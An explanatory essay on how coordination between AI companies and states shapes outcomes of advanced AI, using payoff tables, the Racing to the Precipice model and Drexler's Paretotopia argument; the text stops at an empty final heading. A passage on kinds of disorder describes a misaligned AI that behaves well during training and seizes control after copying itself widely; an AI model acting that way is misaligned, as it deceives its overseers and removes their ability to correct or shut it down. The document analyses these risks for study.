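# How coordination shapes which future follows the development of advanced AI

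## What futures are being compared, and what counts as coordination?

Writers on the long-term effects of artificial intelligence (AI) describe very different futures once machines can do most human work. Some expect unprecedented wealth. Others expect a great war, rule by a handful of people, or a loss of human control over events. Many of these writers think the same machines could lead to good or bad futures, and that the outcome depends heavily on coordination, which roughly means the readiness of rival companies and states to adjust their conduct to one another.

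Suppose AI systems do scientific research many times faster than people can, and robots build factories that make more robots. In one possible future, medicine adds decades of healthy life, and goods are so cheap that an ordinary household lives better than a rich one does now. Elections still change governments, and a country can drop a bad policy. In another possible future, two great powers with the same technology each fear that the other will soon be too strong to resist, and one attacks. The factories make weapons, and the winning government commands an army of machines that never refuses an order, so nobody can remove that government from power.

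Both sketches rest on possibilities that MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. One is enough material abundance for everyone to live in a way that today's billionaires would envy. Another is mass killing by tiny drones; they calculate that one lethal insect-sized drone for each person alive would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. They expect such powerful technology because of how much research AI could do. In their model, a thousandfold increase in research effort would produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They raise the requirement to ten-thousandfold because experiments and equipment slow progress. They project that AI research effort would grow at least ten-billion-fold in the ten years after AI matches human researchers, even with no further growth in compute (the specialised chips and data centres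 that train and run AI). That is a million times the required increase, so the conclusion would hold even if either number were far off, but not if AI turned out to be unable to replace human researchers in some essential part of the work.

### The terms, and the state of AI in late 2026

Transformative AI is AI that affects society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans, though the exact threshold varies. MacAskill and Moorhouse require performance better than that of 90 percent of skilled adults, while *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), requires only the level of the median human. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues define it more strictly,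 as a system that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. Takeoff is the period from when AI automates AI research to when it becomes superintelligent. The transition is the longer period in which AI goes from assisting human work to doing most of it, and the post-transition future is the lasting state of the world afterwards.

By late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the work of building AI, though people still supplied most of the ideas. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents, AI programs that carry out a task over many steps, completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks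 researchers hand over, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). The article also reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea behind the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, its September model, though some described working out ideas for the November model in conversation with an AI assistant. OpenAI's rival Anthropic claims, by its own measure, that its model Claude leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. An outside test produced a weaker result. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent models to discover a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 percent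 of the human technique's gains, though the test covers only one such technique so far. Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) still differ widely. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that some heads of AI laboratories expected AGI within one to four years, while forecasts on the site Metaculus were for about 2033 and a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for human-level machine intelligence. The same survey gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions explain some of this spread, but Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

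### Abundance and order are separate things

Abundance is a large rise in material wealth and capability, and it is shared when most people benefit from it. Disorder is an outcome in which no legitimate human institution steers events. Either can occur without the other.

*Four Futures* (2011), an essay by Peter Frase in the American socialist magazine *Jacobin*, where he is an editor, assumes ever-increasing automation and asks what kind of society might come after capitalism. Frase later expanded it into a book, *Four Futures* (2016), which describes four societies, one for each combination of abundance or scarcity with equality or hierarchy. He called them "ideal types", deliberately simplified, in an interview with the Rosa Luxemburg Stiftung, *We Can Be Certain That Capitalism Will End*.

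If order replaces equality, the scheme gives four cases. Frase's "communism", equal and abundant, is close to the rich and orderly world in the first sketch above. His "rentism" is a rich world ruled by a few. In the New Statesman's summary, the material conditions for luxury exist, but an elite has monopolised the new technologies and patents. His "socialism" is poor but orderly, since environmental limits keep goods scarce while a capable state rebuilds infrastructure and shares risks and rewards fairly. The poor and disordered case, where Frase has "exterminism", could be the aftermath of a war with engineered pathogens, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think could kill most people on Earth.

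The fit is imperfect because hierarchy concerns who gets what, and a legitimate government can preside over great inequality. Rentism becomes disorder in the sense used here only when people outside the elite lose every lawful means of removing it. Output per person could keep rising after that point, so growth figures are a poor test of whether a transition has gone well.

Disorder comes in four kinds. War is the most familiar, and AI could create new reasons for it. A state with a truly effective missile defence could launch a nuclear first strike without fear of retaliation, and a leading power that expects others to acquire such a defence has a reason to strike while it still has the advantage. In a misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend gain lasting control over humans. Such a system might behave well throughout training and try to take control only after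 it had copied itself widely enough to be hard to shut down.

Power capture means that a small group of people uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Dictators have always needed soldiers and officials who might desert them, and MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that an automated army and bureaucracy would remove that need. In erosion, people lose most of their influence over the institutions they live under without anyone seizing power. Firms and governments hand one function after another to AI because it does the job better and because their competitors are doing the same.

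### What counts as coordination

Coordination means that independent actors adjust their conduct to each other to reach an outcome none could reach alone. Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, a study of the politics of the world economy, calls this cooperation and distinguishes it from harmony, in which each party's self-interested policy happens to suit the others. Three AI companies coordinate if each postpones a release on the understanding that the others will too. If they postpone in the same month only because each has found a fault in its own model, the slowdown is accidental and will end once the faults are fixed. On Keohane's account, cooperation requires no goodwill and sometimes no negotiation, and threats can bring it about as well as promises. It arises only where interests at least potentially conflict, since otherwise no one would need to adjust.

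Domination can also produce a single policy for the whole world. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two ways a world government could form: one country or coalition becomes much more powerful than everyone else combined, or the major powers agree on stronger common institutions to manage rapid change and avoid racing each other. The second is coordination, though real cases are harder to classify. Keohane points out that American leadership after the Second World War depended on unequal cooperation, and his definition even includes a state that changes its policy after another has presented it with a fait accompli. When comparing futures, a sensible test for coordination is whether the weaker parties could have refused.

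Regulation within one country is not coordination by itself, because a government that orders its companies to test their models is using its authority over them, and they must obey whatever their competitors do. Such a law also applies only within that country. MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that rapid industrial growth would go ahead if just a few countries declined to limit it. Domestic law becomes part of coordination when two states pass matching rules and each keeps its own in force on condition that the other does.

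Coordination can take place between companies, between states, and between institutions within a state. Sarma and colleagues argue that everyone would learn from good data on how far AI has automated AI research, but that a company that publishes its data alone may hurt its competitive position or attract regulators, so companies may only publish if they do so together. Between states, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a treaty that verifiably binds both sides' automated militaries. Within a state, institutions such as the legislature, the courts and the armed forces can stop a would-be dictator if enough of them refuse to cooperate at the same time. Coordination at each level addresses different dangers, so a treaty that prevents a war between two countries may not prevent a coup in either of them.

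### The claim and its rivals

Three kinds of document bear on the claim, and readers often confuse them. A forecast attaches a probability or a date to an event. A scenario is a detailed, internally consistent account of one possible future, not necessarily a prediction. One example is *AI 2027*, a widely read story of a race between American and Chinese developers. A plan states what someone should do. Sarma and colleagues remark that defence planners prepare for plausible, serious contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. A scenario can therefore be useful even if nobody believes it will come true in detail.

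The claim examined here is that, given the same technology, a world with more coordination has a considerably better chance of ending up orderly and sharing its abundance than a world with less. A single forecast cannot test this claim. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20 percent chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance. Testing the claim requires at least two probabilities, that of a good future with coordination and that of a good future without it. Even the difference between them can mislead, because whatever makes rivals coordinate, such as an early and frightening accident, may also make each of them more careful independently.

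The argument for the claim is that when a technology brings both growth and danger, competition favors the countries or companies most willing to cut corners on safety. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that the more conscientious ones then lower their own standards to keep up. No single actor can escape this by being careful, but an agreement could prevent it if the parties kept it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse reject a rival "all or nothing" view, on which the future depends almost entirely on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. On this view, either the makers fail and humanity permanently loses control, or they succeed and use superintelligent AI to solve everything else. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that some dangers will arrive before aligned superintelligence does, and that some remedies, such as an agreement to share power, are feasible only beforehand,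 while no one yet knows who will be strongest. Power capture is another problem for the view, because capturing power works best with obedient AI. Still, the difficulty of alignment affects how much coordination can achieve. If alignment is easy, even reckless developers will probably avoid an AI takeover. If it is too hard for any feasible delay to help, agreements to go slower achieve little, and only an agreement not to build superintelligent AI would work. Coordination on safety can help most between those extremes, where a few more years of work would determine whether alignment succeeds.

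A second rival view is that the future depends on distribution within countries. Frase asks, in a passage that The New Inquiry's *The End Is Always Near* quotes, whether new technology will give everyone more free time or benefit only the few. MacAskill and Moorhouse explain that the gains could go to the few because, as AI replaces workers, most income comes from capital and land, whose ownership is already much more concentrated than income. A country could keep every international agreement on AI safety and still drift into rentism. This is a strong objection to any claim that treaties alone will bring shared abundance. It is a weaker objection to the claim about order, because redistribution requires a state that has survived the transition and still answers to its citizens.

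Others doubt that the change will be fast enough for this to matter much. Genewein and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AGI will be a "normal technology", a phrase they borrow from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, with effects no larger than those of the internet or the smartphone and slow enough for societies to adapt. Sarma and colleagues help clarify the disagreement by separating three stages: a capability exists somewhere, people put it to wide use, and society measurably changes. When American factories electrified, productivity gains across whole sectors came two to four decades after first adoption. That interval may be a poor guide to AI, because software spreads faster than wiring (ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months) and capable AI might help speed its own adoption. OpenAI's figures for its research agents don't settle how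 quickly society will change, because they cover work inside a single company. Slow adoption would delay abundance, and probably also erosion, which happens through everyday use. It would protect much less against an attacker or a would-be dictator, who needs only one working copy of a dangerous system. As Sarma and colleagues point out, a dangerous capability can have serious consequences before it is in wide use.

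## Why do rivals race when all of them would prefer to go slower?

If competition makes AI developers cut corners, they may continue even after noticing that they are all worse off. Game theorists, who study decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, offer two reasons why sensible rivals may fail to stop. Sometimes each would gain by cutting corners even if everyone else held back, and sometimes each would gladly hold back but doubts that the others will. Reassurance can remove that doubt, but developers in the first situation would still gain by cutting corners.

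### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two AI developers can each choose to be careful or fast. The table gives one developer's made-up payoff for each combination of its own choice and its rival's.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 | 0 |
| Fast | 12 or 7 | 3 |

In a simple example, two AI developers each choose whether to go fast or be careful. Each gets a payoff of 10 if both are careful and 3 if both go fast. If only one goes fast, it gets 12 and the careful one gets 0. Each does better by going fast whatever the other does, so both go fast and get 3, though both would have preferred 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Its only Nash equilibrium (a set of choices from which no player gains by changing course alone) is for both to defect, which here means going fast. The name comes from a thought experiment about two partners in crime who can each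 betray the other or stay silent, which RAND developed in the 1950s, according to its newsletter *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025).

Now suppose going fast alone is worth 7. A developer facing a careful rival does better by being careful, since 10 beats 7, but one facing a fast rival still does better by going fast. If the rival is careful with probability *p*, being careful is worth 10*p* on average and going fast is worth 7*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 4*p*, so being careful is better when *p* is above one half. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. It has two equilibria, one where both developers are careful and one where both go fast. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* shows this with a similar table.

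In the stag hunt, each developer wants to match the other, so anything that makes both confident of the other's caution, such as a delayed release or an open laboratory, gives both a selfish reason to be cautious. In the prisoner's dilemma, that confidence isn't enough, because a developer that is certain of its rival's caution still gains 2 by going fast, so someone has to change the payoffs. A penalty of 5 for going fast alone would reduce the payoff for doing so from 12 to 7 and turn the dilemma into a stag hunt. If inspectors caught only half of all offenders, the expected penalty would be 2.5 and going fast alone would be worth 9.5. Mutual caution would then be stable only between developers who each thought the other at least 86 percent likely to be careful, so weak enforcement helps most where there is already a lot of trust.

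Researchers disagree about which of these games describes the AI race. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios based on game theory, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that even the race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. It starts from the usual assumptions behind the case for racing, which are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care above all about survival. It argues that, on these assumptions, a race raises the risk of great-power war, loss of control over the AI and the undermining of liberal democracy, so a state that cares about survival should prefer mutual restraint.

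*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes a similar case with a payoff table. It raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 on the grounds that cooperation and deterrence reduce the shared risks. Mutual restraint then ranks above racing alone. Roussel (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. But the 5 is an assumption, like the 7 in the table above. These arguments show that the race could be a stag hunt. Whether it is depends on how much a lone fast developer would gain after bearing its own share of the danger, which nobody has measured.

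Two decisions about the same technology can also be different games. An online forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, points out that building nuclear weapons and using them are separate games. If building costs 1 and the side that builds first can take 2 from the other, each side has a reason to build regardless of what the other does. The same reasoning doesn't apply to launching the weapons at a rival that can strike back. Similarly, companies might be in a prisoner's dilemma over training a more capable model and in a stag hunt over whether to release it untested.

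### How much safety do competitors give up?

Real developers can choose from more than two levels of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team chooses how careful to be, and calculates the resulting chance of disaster.

The model has *n* teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it regards a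 rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The maximum µ measures how much skill counts compared with recklessness. When µ is 1, dropping every precaution makes up for the entire gap between the weakest possible team and the strongest. When µ is large, skipping precautions helps a team very little.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All teams then choose the same safety level *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally safe rival. But it also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance when *s* = µ/(*en*), or at full safety if that number exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(*en*). With two teams, full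 enmity and µ at 1, it is one half.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which every team knows everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 1:

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
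| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Lower enmity reduces the danger everywhere in the table, and more teams usually increase it. But more teams can reduce the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to win in a large field. For example, if µ is 5 and enmity is 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3.0 percent with two teams and 1.3 percent with five. Merging teams is therefore usually safer, but not always.

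The odder result is that ignorance is safest. Suppose every team knows every team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the runner-up accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the leader's safety level. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and it can then expect roughly that much. The leader can prevent this only by keeping its own safety no higher than Δ/*e*. With full enmity and a lead of 0.1, the leader therefore runs a 90 percent risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know a rival is close behind has no such reason to cut its precautions. Knowing everyone's capability is safer than knowing only one's own in the table's lower rows, but with two teams, full enmity and µ at 2, it raises the risk from 33 percent to 42.

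In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought total ignorance was close to the real situation, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That assumption is less realistic now that OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures for how much of their research AI does. Sarma and colleagues want companies to publish such data jointly. Judging by the model, companies would have to weigh the risk that a leader may learn its rival is only just behind. But the model covers only information about capability. Every team in it already knows exactly how dangerous a given safety level is, so it can't represent a company that discovers its methods are riskier than it thought. Sharing accident reports might help even where sharing progress reports would hurt. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

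There is a little informal evidence on how much of its lead a company would give up for safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of *AI 2027*, said on a podcast that he had polled an audience of about a hundred people by show of hands, roughly 40 percent of whom worked at leading AI companies. According to the Hungarian site Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?*, he asked how many months ahead of its rivals a company would be when it fully automated its own AI research, and how much of that lead it would give up to proceed more safely. The typical answers were about three months and about a third, which leaves about one month for safety. The leader in the model with full enmity and full information gives up more, since it spends its entire lead on precautions.

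The poll is weak evidence. The audience was not a random sample, people could see each other's hands, and most of them did not work at the companies in question. Respondents were guessing what a company would do, and the people who would decide may not have been in the room. At most, the result suggests that some insiders expect a close race and only modest restraint. That is still of some interest because, in a stag hunt, such expectations can cause the race.

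### Two governments and a shared danger

Armstrong and colleagues assume that everyone is in the race. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, ask instead when a country would choose to hurry. In their RAND model, two countries each choose between a baseline programme and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI and receives the larger prize. If the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks of hurrying, both tend to accelerate. If the perceived risks are greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The difference between these two cases is much like that between 12 and 7 in the table of two developers.

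*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a later RAND paper, models the United States and China in a series of games, each building on the last. The first is a prisoner's dilemma played once. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each country to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (destabilising weapons that an AGI breakthrough might produce), then repeated play, and then the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable.

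Wonder weapons and pre-emptive strikes would do this for obvious reasons, but repetition is more surprising, since it usually helps people cooperate. Suppose the two developers in the prisoner's dilemma above play many rounds, and each permanently stops being careful once the other has gone fast. A developer that goes fast first gains 2 points once and loses 7 in every round after that. It does better by staying careful as long as it values each round at more than about 22 percent of the one before, which is not a demanding condition. But this only holds if there are later rounds in which the victim can retaliate. A country that expects its rival's first breakthrough to be decisive can't rely on punishing it afterwards, which may be partly why repetition helps so little in a race to AGI.

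Root's equilibrium of mutual sabotage resembles a proposal known as MAIM, but there the threat of sabotage is supposed to deter any state from making a bid for AI dominance, much as the threat of nuclear retaliation deters a nuclear attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. If so, MAIM fails as a deterrent, but the objection is weaker against Root's result, since two countries can go on damaging each other's training runs even if neither can stop the other. Sarah Kreps, in a paper for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster development could make relations between the powers more stable rather than less.

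Root finally adds dangers that both countries share and that build up over time: misuse, misaligned AI and the spread of the technology to others. These could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. The made-up payoffs from the prisoner's dilemma show how this might work. If fast development by anyone brings a 10 percent chance of a disaster in which each developer loses 50 points, the expected loss is 5. This turns the game into a stag hunt. Going fast alone is now worth 7, while mutual caution is still worth 10. Going fast remains the better reply to a fast rival, because both payoffs against that rival fall by 5.

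Fear of disaster therefore makes an agreement possible but does not guarantee one. Two frightened governments that distrust each other can still race, because each reasons that the danger will exist anyway and that it had better not come second. Caution would be the better choice regardless of what the rival did only if a second fast developer raised the risk of disaster a good deal, by more than six percentage points with these numbers. More wealth to share could also weaken the temptation to go it alone, if both sides accepted how it was divided.

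### Is AI harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper that he wrote with AI assistance, is much more pessimistic. He sets out to explain why working hours have fallen so much less than John Maynard Keynes predicted in 1930, and concludes that competition in AI has the same structure. A coordination failure is a "structural tragedy", in his terms, if it meets five conditions:

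1. There are at least two independent decision-makers, and none of them can solve the problem alone.
2. Each chooses between restraint and seeking an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays better whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all showed restraint than if nobody did.
5. Structural barriers prevent enforcement, for example because there is no central authority or because nobody can verify compliance.

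Dasdan proves that when all five conditions hold, universal defection is the only equilibrium and it persists, and that removing any one condition breaks the trap. The proof is short because condition 3 by itself makes defection the only equilibrium, and condition 5 rules out the remedies by definition. The theorem describes a prisoner's dilemma with many players and no enforcer, so the important question is whether AI meets the conditions.

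It plainly meets condition 1, though perhaps less severely than Dasdan thinks. He counts laboratories, universities, states and open-source communities, and calls their number large and growing. In a race to superintelligence, only the developers near the front matter, and Abraham and colleagues consider only two. Dasdan himself cites the economist Mancur Olson's finding that small groups coordinate more easily.

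Condition 2 is right that a fast developer harms others by putting pressure on its rivals and endangering bystanders, but the choice is less stark than the condition implies. In *Racing to the Precipice*, two teams with full enmity and no information keep half of their possible precautions when µ is 1, and all of them when µ is 2 or more, without any agreement. This is a counterexample to Dasdan's claim that competition would drive developers to the maximum speed even if they could choose any speed.

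The weakest point in the argument is condition 3. It requires racing to be the better choice even when every rival is careful, and Dasdan supports this by citing the enormous advantages of arriving first. Yet when he defends condition 4, he argues that a hasty winner would probably lose control of its AI, so the expected value of winning is negative "even for the victor". If so, a developer with careful rivals would do better to be careful too, and the race is a stag hunt. Bank runs, one of the test cases he lists as meeting all five conditions, also fail condition 3, because a depositor has no reason to join a run when everyone else leaves their money in the bank. Deposit insurance stopped such runs by assuring depositors that their money was safe even if they were last in the queue.

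Dasdan concedes that condition 4 might fail for a developer confident of winning, which could prefer a race to a shared result. He answers that a disaster would hit winners too, that nobody knows who will win, and that any lead might be temporary. He cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that leads are fragile, because it reached frontier-level reasoning in early 2025 with far fewer resources than its rivals. These are good reasons for a developer that takes the danger seriously, but he admits that they would not persuade one that doesn't. He thinks even that developer would lose something by racing, through duplicated research and bidding wars for staff.

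As for condition 5, no world government exists to enforce an AI treaty, and a developer could copy or conceal software. Dasdan rates enforcement as structurally impossible but says controlling compute could make verification partly possible. Partial verification may be enough. In the example with inspectors, catching half of the offenders made mutual caution stable, given a sufficient penalty and a good deal of trust.

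Dasdan then compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, which states have controlled substantially but imperfectly. AI looks harder to control on all eight of his measures. Chemical and biological weapons are unreliable and have limited military value, and nuclear weapons are valuable for deterrence but have little economic value. AI could bring both military and economic power, a point he counts twice under different names. Inspectors can see weapons plants and can tell reactor fuel from bomb-grade uranium, but a hospital and an army may use the same AI model. AI also brings prestige rather than the stigma attached to the older weapons. States that gave those weapons up could fall back on conventional arms, but he sees no substitute for AI. Governments had decades of warning about the older weapons and may have only years with AI. He also considers AI much easier to start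 developing than nuclear weapons.

Several of these differences are real, and those about civilian use and inspection are especially serious for anyone drafting a treaty. The claim about easy entry fits badly with the paper's statement elsewhere that developers who can't raise money for massive computing power risk obsolescence. States reached agreements on nuclear weapons despite their high military value, so one unfavorable feature doesn't always prevent agreement, but three kinds of weapon are too few to show which of the eight features matter most.

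Dasdan's numbers also don't support the size of the gap he claims. His "Tragedy Index" rates each of the five conditions at 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and takes the geometric mean. AGI scores 3,981, against 1,000 for nuclear rivalry and for climate change. He describes this as orders of magnitude harder, but the difference is a factor of four, and lowering each of AGI's three top ratings by one step would remove it. He presents the index as a heuristic, and it is best read as a summary of his own judgements. His real-world test is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years. The war is a poor guide to rivals at peace, because countries already fighting each other have far less to lose by escalating.

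### Divided players and unknown risks

All of these models treat a country or company as a single player, and most give it better information than any real one has. Abraham and colleagues openly assume that governments steer what firms do, that both countries have the same information and perceive the same risks, and that AGI is certain to arrive. No real government or company is in this position, but dropping these assumptions often makes the race harder to stop.

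The stag hunt described earlier treats each country as a single player. Suppose instead that each country has three leading companies, and that one fast company is enough to make the whole country fast. If each company has an 80 percent chance of being careful, independently of the others, all three are careful only 51 percent of the time. That is barely above the minimum probability at which the other country should be careful too. A government that can't control its own companies therefore has trouble reassuring its rival, however sincere it is, and a domestic law that binds all three companies might reassure the rival more than a diplomatic promise. Divisions within a country can also slow a race, for instance when a legislature refuses to fund it.

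Poor information can start a race that neither side has any reason to want. If each of two developers would get 7 from going fast alone but believes that the other would get 12, each expects the other to go fast and does the same. They are in a stag hunt but behave as if they were in a prisoner's dilemma. The reassuring result about ignorance in *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't apply here, because the teams in its model are ignorant only of capability and know exactly what their rivals want.

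Disagreement about the risk can start a race in these models. Uncertainty alone is not a problem for them, because a developer can act on its best estimate. In the earlier example, a disaster costs each developer 50 points, and the temptation to go fast alone disappears once the chance of disaster exceeds 4 percent. A developer that puts the chance at 3 percent will go fast whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 5 percent would go slow if the first developer did, but since the first won't, it does better to go fast too. One unworried developer is therefore enough to start the race, and the two estimates are close enough that both could be reasonable. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will keep favouring acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the global risks. This is a demanding standard, because each side must accept that the danger is serious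 and also be confident that the other side accepts it.

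## Does the prospect of abundance make cooperation easier?

Rivals that fear a disaster may still race, because neither wants to come second. The prospect of great wealth might weaken that motive. If advanced AI could make everyone far richer, a state might do better to settle for part of the gains than to gamble on getting all of them.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect states such as the United States and China to compete by default for a larger share of the world's resources, perhaps sabotaging each other in the process. But they argue that if settling for a smaller share helped the world reach abundance safely, that share could be worth more than a state should expect to gain by trying to win. Leaders who foresaw this would care more about managing the change well and less about increasing their share.

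### How small a share is worth accepting?

An example with invented numbers shows when this holds. Suppose two equally matched states race to superintelligence, with a 40 percent chance of a catastrophe that leaves nothing for anyone. Otherwise, one of them wins everything. Both are equally likely to win, so each state's overall chance is half of 60 percent, or 30 percent. If they cooperate, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10 percent, and a state has a 90 percent chance of receiving its agreed share, *s*, of the world's wealth.

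A state that values wealth linearly, so that twice as much is twice as good, compares 0.9*s* with 0.30 and accepts any share above one third. A state whose satisfaction rises with the square root of its wealth needs four times as much wealth to be twice as satisfied. It compares 0.9√*s* with 0.30 and accepts any share above one ninth. Two linear states can therefore agree on any split that gives each more than one third, and two square-root states can agree on any split that gives each more than one ninth.

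Part of this willingness comes from safety and part from diminishing returns. If racing were as safe as cooperating, the linear state would demand at least half and the square-root state at least a quarter. MacAskill and Moorhouse also claim that a guaranteed 20 percent of power and resources is worth more than a 20 percent chance of controlling everything. That claim depends entirely on diminishing returns, since a linear state would be indifferent. They point out that American guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume people are considerably more risk-averse than the square-root state. But those guidelines describe ordinary citizens, and the founder of an AI company may be unusually willing to take risks.

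Unequal rivals can also reach a deal. A leader with linear utility and an 80 percent chance of winning if no catastrophe occurs demands a share of at least 53 percent, while its rival accepts anything above 13 percent. But if each thinks it has the 80 percent chance, each demands at least 53 percent, and no split satisfies them both. Two equally overconfident states with square-root utility would each accept 28 percent, so they could still agree.

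These results do not depend on how much wealth AI creates. Whether it makes the world ten or a thousand times richer, a racer and a cooperator are dividing the same world, so the minimum shares stay the same. The argument so far shows that a safer path makes cooperation attractive, but further argument is needed to show that abundance does.

### Drexler's Paretotopia

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, made one such argument in a 2018 talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and developed it in a later essay of the same name in AI Prospects. Economists call a change Pareto-preferred if at least one party gains and nobody loses. Drexler's "Paretotopia" is a set of futures that nearly everyone would strongly prefer to the present.

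He compares a world whose resources grow by half with one whose resources grow a thousandfold, and asks how tempting it is in each to take 90 percent of the total instead of half. He assumes logarithmic utility, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same. The table shows both cases for two rivals that start with one unit each. The last row adds the assumption that a failed grab leaves the grabber with only the unit it started with.

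| | Resources grow by half | Resources grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Each side's holding after an equal split | 1.5 | 1,000 |
| Grabber's holding after taking 90% | 2.7 | 1,800 |
| Rival's holding after the grab | 0.3 | 200 |
| Chance of failure at which the grab stops being worthwhile | 59% | 8% |

In the first case, a successful grab leaves the rival poorer than before, so both sides have good reason to fight. In the second, even the loser ends up 200 times richer. The grabber multiplies its holding by 1.8 in both cases, so with logarithmic utility it gains the same extra satisfaction, but the amount it stands to lose if the grab fails is different. Drexler adds that greed provokes resistance, which makes failure more likely, and that a war could destroy far more than the prize.

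He also thinks logarithmic utility understates his case. Someone living on \$100,000 a year would care much more about doubling that income than about having \$200 million a year instead of \$100 million. But, as Drexler stresses, the argument holds only if decision-makers treat the whole expansion as a single choice. A government that bargains over each year's growth separately faces a long series of decisions more like the middle column.

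How much growth people expect therefore matters. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century's worth of technological progress would more than double average incomes, and that AI and robot labour could raise them far higher. In a RAND growth model, AI that fully replaces human workers adds an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, compared with AI that only assists them. RAND presents this as an upper bound on the economic benefits. This extra growth would make the economy about 45 percent larger after ten years, close to Drexler's first case, and would take about 185 years to produce a thousandfold difference. A government that believes this model has little reason to be persuaded by Drexler's argument.

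Official economics has largely set aside the possibility of explosive growth. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that AI able to do every human task would bring such growth, but it mostly analyzes narrower systems. Drexler expected this kind of resistance. He proposed that unofficial groups draft agreements acceptable to parties as different as the American military and the Chinese Communist Party, so that governments would have them ready when events discredited their assumptions. The plan's weakness is that this might happen only after the race had become hard to stop.

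AI could also help by making countries richer, and therefore more careful, before it creates catastrophic dangers. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that richer societies tend to spend more on safety and seem less likely to go to war, perhaps because people with more to lose become more cautious.

### Letting machines do the bargaining

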